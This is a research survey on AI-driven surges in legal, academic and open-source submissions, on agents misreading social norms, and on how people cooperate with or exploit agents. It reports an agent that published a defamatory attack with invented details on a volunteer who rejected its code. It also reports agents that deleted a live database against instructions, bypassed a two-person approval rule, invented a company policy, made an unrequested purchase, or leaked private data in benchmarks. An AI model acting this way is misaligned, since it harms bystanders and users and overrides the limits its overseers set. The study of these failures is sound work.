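Researchers have better data on US federal courts. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that people without lawyers were involved in about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases from 2005 to 2022, and in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 by May.

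A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, file alone or drop the matter. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model this choice in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person filing alone wins 30% of the time and puts $1,500 worth of effort into drafting. Filing alone is then best for claims worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. Smaller claims are not worth bringing, and larger ones justify a lawyer. If AI reduces the drafting effort to $300 worth, the range widens to between $1,000 and about $15,700. Some of the people newly filing alone would otherwise have dropped the matter, and others would have hired a lawyer.

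To separate AI from other causes, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. A change in how a court records or processes cases should affect both groups, but prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of cases with a self-represented party rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend. The comparison is imperfect because about nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. A version of the analysis meant to handle such differences also found a clear increase.

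Differences between types of case also suggest that the effort of drafting matters. In civil rights cases, where the plaintiff has to write a full complaint, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025. California small-claims filings, which need only a one-page form, did not rise.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignored economic hardship, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would mainly raise the number of defendants without lawyers, which fell slightly, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled to 39,167. The response also points out that federal agencies cut back on enforcement in 2025, which may have left people to bring their own cases. This explanation fits the timing of the largest jump and is harder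 to rule out. Comparing with prisoners doesn't settle the question, because weaker consumer protection mostly affects people outside prison.

Each self-represented case also creates more work than before. These cases take about as long to finish as they used to, but by mid-2025 they averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. An entry records a step such as a motion, a reply or an order. Counting both the extra cases and the extra entries per case, Shah and Levy found that the total number of entries per court was 158% above its average before AI.

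### Conferences and open-source projects

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's published list for 2027 has 1,665. If three members of its 99-person committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers to read instead of about 24.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicts many more mediocre papers. It also says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. Better error detection would not help with such papers, because they may be correct and still make poor conference talks if the speaker cannot answer questions. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences in theoretical computer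 science.

For 2027, STOC limits each author to five papers, names the authors, requires public posting and asks for disclosure of substantial AI use. Authors must also record a video explaining the work. The five-paper limit is loose, since 333 people could have produced all 1,665 papers by each submitting five solo papers. It restrains a few prolific authors but does little to limit submissions from a large number of new ones. ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, allowed 20 papers per author, but only one for people who had never published at a major conference in the field. By STOC's count, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. Nobody knows how many either conference would have received without limits.

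Volunteers who maintain open-source software are more exposed, because anyone can send them code or report a flaw, and many have no paid staff. An agent can write a false report of a security flaw in a minute, and a maintainer might spend two hours tracing code to disprove it. Twenty such reports a week would be a full-time job. Bug bounties, which pay for reports of real flaws, make this worse. If the reward is $500 and a generated report has a 1% chance of being right, sending it is profitable on average if it costs less than $5. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after a run of poor AI-written ones. That removed the incentive to send speculative reports, but it also ended rewards for people who find real flaws. Refusing contributions also carries risks. One agent published an attack on a maintainer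 who had rejected its code.

### The case that the demand was always there

Many people who have a right never use it because using it is too much work. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026), a campaigner on nicotine policy describes trying to get documents from the European Commission. Requests are free, but he often waits months for an answer, and to appeal he has to find case law and write a legal argument within 15 working days. He is building an agent to draft the requests and appeals, and he will approve everything it sends. It has cost about €50 so far, and he expects it to cut his work on a request from a couple of days to less than an hour. He calls the likely surge in requests "legitimate demand that the system has historically managed to suppress".

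The US data give some support for this. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used features of the writing to flag complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. The flagged complaints were more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so habitual litigants can't account for all of them. Governments have also planned on some eligible people not claiming benefits. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. An agent that helps a pensioner claim money the law already grants her creates a budget problem for the department, but it is hard to call that abuse.

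The counterargument is that many of the added claims fail, and each one delays other people's cases. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and flagged complaints were no more likely to win. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, warns that claimants may wait longer because judges have to examine AI-generated arguments carefully too.

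The threshold model predicts that the success rate will fall as filing gets cheaper. When filing costs £90, only people with a lot to gain or a good chance of winning bother, and a lower cost brings in weaker claims as well as smaller ones. The number of people who win can still rise. Suppose a court goes from receiving 1,000 claims and upholding 25% of them to receiving 1,500 and upholding 21%. It upholds 315 claims instead of 250, so 65 more people get what they are legally owed, but it also has to reject 435 more claims. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those 65 people gain and how long everybody else has to wait.

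Court decisions also leave out some of the people who gain. In the German state of Saxony, claimants' success rate in decided cases fell from 23.4% in 2024 to 21.2% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The authority conceded another 1,403 cases, and 576 ended in a settlement. Some of these claimants may be people who would not otherwise have challenged a wrong decision. But claimants also withdrew 5,643 cases, and courts may already have spent considerable time on some of them.

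The evidence probably supports both sides in part. Easier filing has brought new people into the courts, but so far there is little sign that it has made them more likely to win. A response that only reduces the number of filings would undo the gain in access without improving the remaining claims.

### Fees

Governments can introduce fees quickly. Australia considered bringing back charges for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. taz (2026) reported in November that Germany's state justice ministers wanted measures against AI-generated urgent applications to the social courts, possibly including a "protective fee".

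A fee does not guarantee a manageable number of cases. US federal courts charge $405 to file, though poor litigants can ask for a waiver, and filings by people without lawyers still nearly doubled. To limit cases, a fee has to be large compared with what people hope to gain. This is a serious problem in social courts, because someone who asks for an urgent order after her benefits have stopped can't pay it. Many jurisdictions also forbid charging people to apply for welfare.

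Refunding the fee to people who win would make it fairer. In the refund example, the woman who was certain to win £70 would get her £75 back and lose only the £5 it cost her to file. Someone with a 10% chance of winning £700 has the same expected benefit, but he would lose the fee nine times out of ten, so he would not file. The fee would then discourage weak claims more than small ones. The woman would still need £75 up front, and neither version of the fee would lead people to write shorter letters.

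### Limits and identity checks

A limit on requests per person works against someone who sends hundreds, but does little about a surge of people who each file once. The flagged complaints in US courts came disproportionately from first-time filers, so limits on repeat litigants would miss much of that increase. ICLR's one-paper limit does restrain newcomers, but it also holds back a talented student whose first two papers are both good.

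Limits also require a way to tell people apart. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services, because they let an office enforce limits automatically and fill in information it already holds. They did not measure whether such checks reduce flooding. The checks make access harder for people without the right documents or a suitable phone. Cruder controls can also shut out bystanders. When Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan, anyone who shared an address with a mass submitter could have lost the chance to comment.

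A page limit would deal more directly with the 4,000-page submission. It would also force claimants to choose their best arguments, which is hard without legal training, though an agent could help with that too.

### Asking for work that an agent can't do

STOC's video requirement is better-targeted friction because it mainly burdens authors who don't understand their own papers. The *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Someone who understands the paper can record this in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't would have to learn the subject first.

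Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. Watching all 1,665 at 25 minutes each would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. The rule is harder on authors who are nervous on camera or speak little English, although they can ask STOC for an exception. The rule also works only while AI cannot fake a convincing speaker, and that may change.

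This approach suits institutions that need to know whether a person understands something. A benefits office needs to know whether a claimant is entitled to money, which doesn't depend on how well they can explain the rules. In-person appointments would keep agents out, but they would also keep out people who are ill, live far away or can't take time off work.

### Redesigning the service

An office can also make each case quicker to handle instead of relying on friction to limit demand. If a structured form cut the time per case by 40%, an office that can handle 6,000 cases could handle 10,000, enough for everyone who would file when filing costs £5. The flat small-claims figures in California fit this idea, since AI saves little effort on a one-page form. But they don't show that a form would reduce demand elsewhere. More people usually apply when a form is simpler, so the office has to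 be ready for them.

The Neue Richtervereinigung, a German judges' association, proposes digital access to the social courts with assistance for claimants, building on pilot projects in the civil courts. Claimants could then answer the questions a judge has instead of submitting a long AI-written brief. Some disputes will not fit the questions, so claimants would still need room to explain.

Redesign takes money, new laws and often years. Schmitz and colleagues found redesign in 13 of their 84 cases, all of it small, such as a service for checking whether a case number is genuine. Governments added friction in 14 cases. They can add friction immediately, so a government that waits for a surge before acting will tend to choose it, even if a redesign would have served people better.

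### AI on the receiving side

The most common response in the dataset was to use AI to process the requests. Governments did so in 21 cases, for example to sort comments on British planning proposals or detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. Most of these tools handle one step, and a person makes the decision. STOC also lets reviewers use language models if a paper's authors consent, but people remain responsible for the decisions.

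Automating decisions is the only response that gets easier as fast as filing does, and it doesn't stop anyone from filing. It can still lead to refusals later, and Beckett points out that a model trained on an institution's past decisions will reproduce its past refusals. Many laws also restrict automated decisions, and a claimant may find it hard to challenge a refusal that no official can explain.

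Beckett also worries about both sides automating. His agent would appeal a refusal, the Commission's system could answer with another refusal, and his agent would then draft a complaint to the EU Ombudsman. The Ombudsman already handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024. Each step would take the two sides almost no effort, but the Ombudsman's staff would have to read the whole exchange unless they used AI too.

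## Why do agents misread the norms of human settings?

Fees and limits control the number of requests, but even one request can cause trouble if the agent making it doesn't understand how people there expect each other to behave. In February 2026, an agent offered a small code improvement to matplotlib, a free Python plotting library. When a volunteer turned it down, the agent published an attack on him.

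### The rejected contribution

Shambaugh, the volunteer, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and its maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code. They had begun requiring every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had no such person. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision.

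Willison (2026) notes that the agent picked an issue labelled "Good first issue", which software projects use to mark easy tasks for newcomers. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, this issue was open only to human contributors. A reader's comment under Shambaugh's post explains that the maintainers leave such issues unsolved so that new contributors can practise on them. An agent that fixes one takes away that chance to practise, even if its code is good.

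MJ Rathbun answered the rejection with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. In the post, it called the rejection prejudice and blamed it on insecurity. The agent later apologised and kept sending code to other projects.

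The person who ran the agent then came forward anonymously. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh quotes their explanation that this was a "social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack.

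OpenClaw agents read a file that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". It did not mention attacking anyone. The agent could edit the file, and its operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared in it.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. As evidence for the first explanation, he points to 59 hours of continuous activity and to long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched by hand. But the operator's story can't be verified, and nobody else has records of what the operator told the agent during those hours.

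### Four ways to get a norm wrong

An agent may not know that a norm exists. When the agent MJ Rathbun submitted its code, it probably didn't know that the issue was only for people. The label did not mention agents, and the maintainers had explained the restriction in a separate discussion. An agent that finds an open problem and submits a fix within an hour of arriving is much less likely to learn of such a restriction than someone who has followed the project for a few weeks.

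Agents also apply the norms of one setting in another. MJ Rathbun's post followed the pattern of a protest against discrimination, in which naming the person responsible can be brave. But the post named a volunteer who had applied a project rule to a software agent.

Most misreadings happen in ordinary tasks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send Nora the remaining items because she wanted a status update. The agent sent her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. A complete list would have been right if the user had wanted it for himself, but a status update normally leaves out personal errands.

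OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, may have made a similar mistake. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen on Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. A search on a shopping site usually succeeds when it ends in a purchase, but someone who asks a friend to find cheap eggs expects to hear a price and a place.

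An agent can also know a norm and still put its task first. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The founder had repeatedly told it not to make changes, and it later wrote that it had acted "without permission", so ignorance of the rule can't explain the deletion. But a model's later account is weak evidence of what caused its actions. The task may have outweighed the instruction, or the instruction may have stopped having much effect by then.

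Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the most likely reply in many settings is one that only a person could truthfully give. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used an AI support agent that answered customers as "Sam". When customers complained about a login bug, Sam told them it was expected behaviour under a single-device policy, which did not exist. Support staff often answer complaints by citing a policy, and the agent gave the same kind of reply. Customers took it as the company's official position, complained in public and, according to some reports, cancelled their subscriptions.

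The company may have chosen the name Sam, so the model's training may not have been the only source of the confusion. Disclosure would have helped too, regardless of what the law requires. An agent in Anthropic's Project Deal similarly talked about moving house.

Several of these explanations can fit the same behaviour. Operator may have misunderstood the errand, or it may have ignored a rule about asking before spending money. The difference matters because telling an agent about a norm helps only if it didn't already know the norm.

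### What 695 incidents can and can't show

Wang and colleagues took the egg, Replit and Cursor cases from two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records on June 17, 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They dropped 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

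Two researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 of the remaining 695 incidents and grouped the descriptions. They revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and settled on 12 types of failure. An incident can belong to several types. To check the definitions, the two researchers coded 139 incidents separately, and they mostly agreed.

Two of the types matter most to bystanders and counterparties. In the 88 "unclear agent role" incidents, people did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what position or authority it had. In the 261 "boundary violation" incidents, an agent reached further or did more than its user understood they had asked for.

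The researchers also split the incidents by autonomy. A person took part in each step in 453 of them, and the agent led the work in the other 242. Both types of failure occur at both levels but take different forms. When a person takes part in each step, confusion about an agent's role usually stays within one conversation, though it can still do serious harm. A chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address, and he died trying to get there. When agents act alone, they can mislead people who never chose to talk to one. For about a week, a bot answered questions on Reddit, including some about suicide, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them.

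Boundary violations also change as autonomy increases. When a student asked a low-autonomy image tool to make her photo look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could see the result and discard it. A highly autonomous agent often acts before anyone looks, and the effects may reach a stranger such as Shambaugh. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member from a waiting list and could not put them back. The member had no connection with the agent or its user.

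Boundary violations occurred in 170 low-autonomy incidents and 91 high-autonomy ones, but they make up 38% of the incidents at each level. The difference in counts only reflects how many incidents of each kind the databases hold, so it doesn't show that agents overstep less when they work alone. Neither the counts nor the percentages measure the risk per task, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so comparing the two levels partly means comparing old products with new ones.

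The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing types, which suggests that the list of types is fairly complete.

A bigger limitation is that the databases rely on news reports, which over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-speaking countries. Breaches of everyday norms rarely make the news. For example, a grieving customer who gets a tactless message from an agent may just stop using the shop. None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller, and the data predate Meta's Muse.

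### Whether agents share information appropriately

Unlike incident records, experiments can measure how often agents misread norms, at least on the tasks they include. Most of these experiments concern privacy and use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient's diagnosis, for instance, may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The same person can also be entitled to information in one setting but not in another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes scenarios of this kind, in which the agent should withhold what the person asks for. For example, a doctor who meets a patient's assistant at a party shouldn't get an update on the patient's symptoms.

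Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. Each task had a list of facts the agent could share and a list of facts it should keep from certain people. The agent saw neither list, but it could always finish the task using only the shareable facts. In one task, someone in human resources asked for an update on a job candidate. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, found a confidential background check and sent its contents to the hiring manager.

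Each agent combines a model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools. The table shows results for each of the eight models in the framework where it leaked least.

| Model and framework | Completed the task | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
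| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6, Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google ADK | 99.3% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All the models did the work well, so completion rates are a poor guide to their discretion. The leak rate also varied with the framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code.

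Claude Opus 5's leaks are concentrated in certain tasks, where it tends to repeat the same mistake. It leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of the tasks. If every task were equally risky and each run independent, an agent that leaks 32.5% of the time would do so on 86% of them (1 − 0.675⁵). This pattern looks more like a consistent misjudgment of what is appropriate than like random carelessness.

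Agents were better at protecting information that is obviously sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A card number is private in almost any setting, while a hotel booking is fine to send to a travel companion but might be awkward to send to a boss. Agents seem to have learned which kinds of information are secret better than they have learned who should receive other kinds.

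The rates are much too high to represent everyday use, so the rankings are more informative than the percentages. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked, and worded the instructions to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. On the other hand, every task has one user and a fairly clear recipient. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites work by Ruzzetti and colleagues in which assistants leaked substantially more in group conversations, where each disclosure has to suit everybody present.

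Goel and Gurevych found a similar spread among 15 agents in 117 scenarios. The average agent leaked in 67.9% of them, though these scenarios also came from a search for difficult cases. Some low scores came from refusing to act. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of them and leaked in about a third of the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 declined almost none and leaked in 13.7%.

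An attempted fix, tested on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, required the agent to name the recipient and list the norms that applied to them before writing a message. Among the tasks the agents attempted, the leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of messages that contained everything they should rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The instruction did not state the norms, so in most of these cases the agents must have been able to work them out but had failed to consider them before writing.

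A second model that edited each message before it was sent cut leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% of all scenarios, but it deleted so much that only 22.5% of messages still contained what the recipient needed. The second model had no information about the task, so it could not identify which details belonged in the message.

### Learning who should give way

Some norms are harder to put into words. A driver and a pedestrian who reach a crossing at the same time usually work out who goes first within a second or two, without speaking. Yang, Liu and colleagues built a computer game based on this situation to find out what people do and whether agents can learn it (*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, 2026).

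One player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian. Both started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross won another 50. If they collided, the driver's score became −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The pair therefore did best if one sped through while the other kept a steady speed and let them pass. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people.

Researchers gave five small, fast language models control of one player at moments taken from recordings of a game. When given only a description of the game, three of the models raised the estimated risk of a collision but did not get across first more often. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but yielded too much.

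By comparing the rounds that went well with those that went badly, Yang and colleagues identified three principles. The first is that both players should be able to tell early how the round will end. They measured this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which adds up over the three possible endings (pedestrian first, car first, collision), each with probability *p*. If one ending has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, *h* is about 0.57. If all three are equally likely, it is about 1.58. In good rounds *h* fell quickly, while in collisions it stayed high until late.

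Another principle is that the players' attitudes should complement each other. The researchers gave each player an angle, from 0° for a player who cares only about their own progress to 90° for one who cares only about the other player's. In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90° because one player pushed ahead and the other yielded. A lower total means both are racing, and a higher total means both are waiting.

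The remaining principle is to respect relative advantage. Players usually let whoever started closer or faster go first. When a car and a pedestrian started equal, the car tended to go first, perhaps because the pedestrian had more to lose. Collisions happened when players didn't respect this order.

The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small programs to copy the decisions DeepSeek-V4-Flash made under different instructions. When the instructions included the three principles, the agent and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as when the instructions gave only the bare description, and 43% more than two people did. The human partners also did better with this version of the agent than with any other.

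However, much of that gain came from plain caution. A version that put avoiding collisions first came within about 12% of the best joint score, which makes sense when the pair loses 250 points for a crash.

Respecting relative advantage mattered a lot when an agent met a copy of itself, but little when a model played against recorded humans, who had already decided whether to yield. Two identical agents will both go or both wait unless something in their situation determines which should go first. As copies of a few models spread through human settings, they will often meet each other, and a norm that people barely notice could then prevent many deadlocks.

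Programs that learned from recorded rounds of the game never matched the agent given explicit principles. The program trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on weaker ones, probably because its data didn't show how people recover from a bad start. The game had a score that showed which rounds went well. A mailing list or neighbourhood group has no such score, and its members may disagree about whether an exchange went well.

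### House rules, rebukes and questions

The simplest remedy is to write the norms down where agents will read them. If Matplotlib had put "human contributors only" on the issue, the agent might have left it alone. But agents don't always follow what they read. The founder who used Replit's agent had written his instruction down several times, and the agent still broke it. Wang and colleagues note that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against everything else it has been told. An important rule needs a technical barrier, such as an account that can't delete the database.

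Written rules also fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that plain text often leaves out how a norm connects to its reasons, and that developers end up patching vague principles one failure at a time. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using one about themselves. If matplotlib's rule included the reason, that newcomers need easy problems to learn from, an agent might infer that it shouldn't post the full solution in the comments either. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent norms with their reasons, but acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

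People learn many norms by watching what happens to those who break them. Agents could do the same, since rejections and rebukes on public sites stay up for later agents to read. Shambaugh says he wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents, to help them understand how to behave.

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a rebuke, however. In a second post, MJ Rathbun listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned from the rejection. Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents that saw others disclose private information became more likely to treat such information as shareable. An agent that spends its time among other agents may learn their norms instead of those of the people it will later deal with.

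Asking first would have prevented the egg purchase. Asking helps less when the person who answers doesn't know the norm or doesn't want to be bothered. MJ Rathbun told its operator about comments on its code, and the operator told it not to ask. A principal who had never contributed to matplotlib couldn't have explained the label. The maintainers could have, but if every visiting agent asked them, the questions would become another kind of flooding.

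Wang and colleagues list other ways approval steps can fail: agents skip them, the one action that matters has no approval step, or people approve everything out of habit. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

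A deeper objection to all these remedies is that norms conflict and change, so there may be no settled answer for an agent to learn. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and concludes that neither fixed rules nor a list of secrets drawn up in advance will be enough. MJ Rathbun appealed to the open-source norm of judging code on its merits, while Shambaugh appealed to another open-source norm, making room for learners, and a few of Shambaugh's readers sided with the agent. Matplotlib adopted its rule about human involvement in response to the surge in AI-written code, so a model trained on older discussions would not have learned it.

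The privacy benchmarks mostly avoid cases where people disagree about what should be shared. Guo and colleagues treated a fact as private only if a language model rated sharing it as wrong from three points of view, including that of someone who cares little about privacy. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but they don't show how agents handle contested cases. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that their judgments may not hold in other cultures or organisations.

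An agent doesn't need a complete list of norms to avoid the worst outcomes, though the objection is right that no list will ever be complete. When it can't tell which norm applies, it can choose the action that is easiest to undo. Under either norm, publicly attacking Shambaugh by name was bad, and asking him why he had closed the request would have been harmless.

### When people misread agents

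Institutions and individuals also misread messages from agents, or messages that look as if an agent wrote them. Under Shambaugh's follow-up post, one commenter recommended their own software for controlling agents. Another reader thought the commenter was an AI agent advertising its code. The first commenter replied that the accusation was defamatory, conceding that AI had generated the comment but insisting on being human. Others remained unconvinced, and nobody settled the question.

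Polished writing used to be some evidence of effort in some settings and a warning sign in others. Suppose 5% of the inquiries a landlord receives are scams, and that scammers write in smooth, generic prose 80% of the time, while honest applicants do so 5% of the time. A smooth message then has a 46% chance of being a scam, so the landlord is wise to be careful. If half of the honest applicants start using agents that write this way, the chance falls to about 7%. A landlord who keeps ignoring smooth messages will then turn away more than half of the honest applicants.

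Odd behaviour can mislead in the same way. A reply sent at three in the morning, two seconds after the question, might once have pointed to a fraudulent script, but it may now come from a tenant's honest agent. Online shops that block all bots already make this mistake. Courts could wrong many first-time litigants if they treated the style of AI-written complaints as a sign of bad faith.

There is little evidence on how often such misreadings happen, partly because a person whose message gets no answer rarely learns why. The landlord could avoid some misreadings by checking something scammers find hard to fake, such as whether the applicant will come to a viewing, instead of judging how the message is written.

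## How do people treat agents, and when do they take advantage of them?

Someone who recognises that they are dealing with an agent still has to decide whether to treat it as fairly as they would a person or take whatever it lets them take. Economists and psychologists studied this choice long before agents like Muse existed, mostly by having people play games against machines for small sums of money.

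### Games with a cooperative machine

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earns per round in the version from Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026).

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| You defect | 37 | 17 |

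A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 37 instead of 30 if the other cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 17 instead of the 30 they would get if both cooperated.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the payoff from defecting. In this version, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so on average four more followed. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then always defects, defecting gains you 7 points now but loses you 13 in each later round, or 52 on average. If your partner cooperates no matter what, there is no such penalty, and over an average game of five rounds you would earn 185 points by always defecting and 150 by always cooperating.

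*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people defect against machines more because they trust them to cooperate and see an easy profit than because they distrust them. Its participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as people, but returned the cooperation less often.

The clearest evidence comes from a trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while leaving the first with nothing. The second player knows that the first has trusted them, so fear of being cheated can't explain a selfish choice. Among American participants, 75% chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

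Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the experiment in Japan, using data from 2021. Among Japanese participants, 66% chose the equal split with a person and 56% with an AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The study was too small to show that they treat both alike, but they exploited the AI significantly less than Americans did. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a person averaged only 1.5.

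The AI in these games was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and its points went to nobody. A participant could reasonably think that taking them hurt no one.

Older research is consistent with this. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people tended to act more selfishly and tried to exploit the machines. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, machines sustained more cooperation than people did, but only when participants didn't know they were playing with machines. This suggested a trade-off between being honest about what the machines were and getting people to cooperate with them. None of these machines was a modern language model, so the results are best treated as historical background.

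### Partners that can talk

In recent experiments with language models, the gap between how well people treat humans and machines is smaller, and some experiments find no gap. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for a real participant who kept the winnings, so exploiting it took money from a person. People cooperated in 49% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas when ChatGPT decided for the other player and in 56% when that player decided for themselves. They trusted ChatGPT in 62% of cases, compared with 74% for the human player.

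When participants couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. This supports the older finding about hidden machines. However, participants in the open condition gave separate answers for a person and the AI, and seeing the two cases side by side may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

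Neither side could talk in that experiment, but Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) allowed messages in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before the round began. Partners were either people or agents with one of three personalities. A selfish agent pursued its own interests, a cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and a fair agent weighed both players' interests but slightly favoured its own.

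The fair agents were the only ones people cooperated with about as much as they did with other people. People cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept every promise. Participants who met the cooperative agents were also divided about whether others would return the cooperation or exploit it. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't reveal whether partners were machines, so hiding an overgenerous agent's identity would not have made people cooperate with it as much as with other people.

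The fair agents sometimes broke promises, and people cooperated most with agents that broke them occasionally. This is only a correlation, and the fair agents differed from the others in more than their honesty, so the finding is not enough to conclude that agents should sometimes lie.

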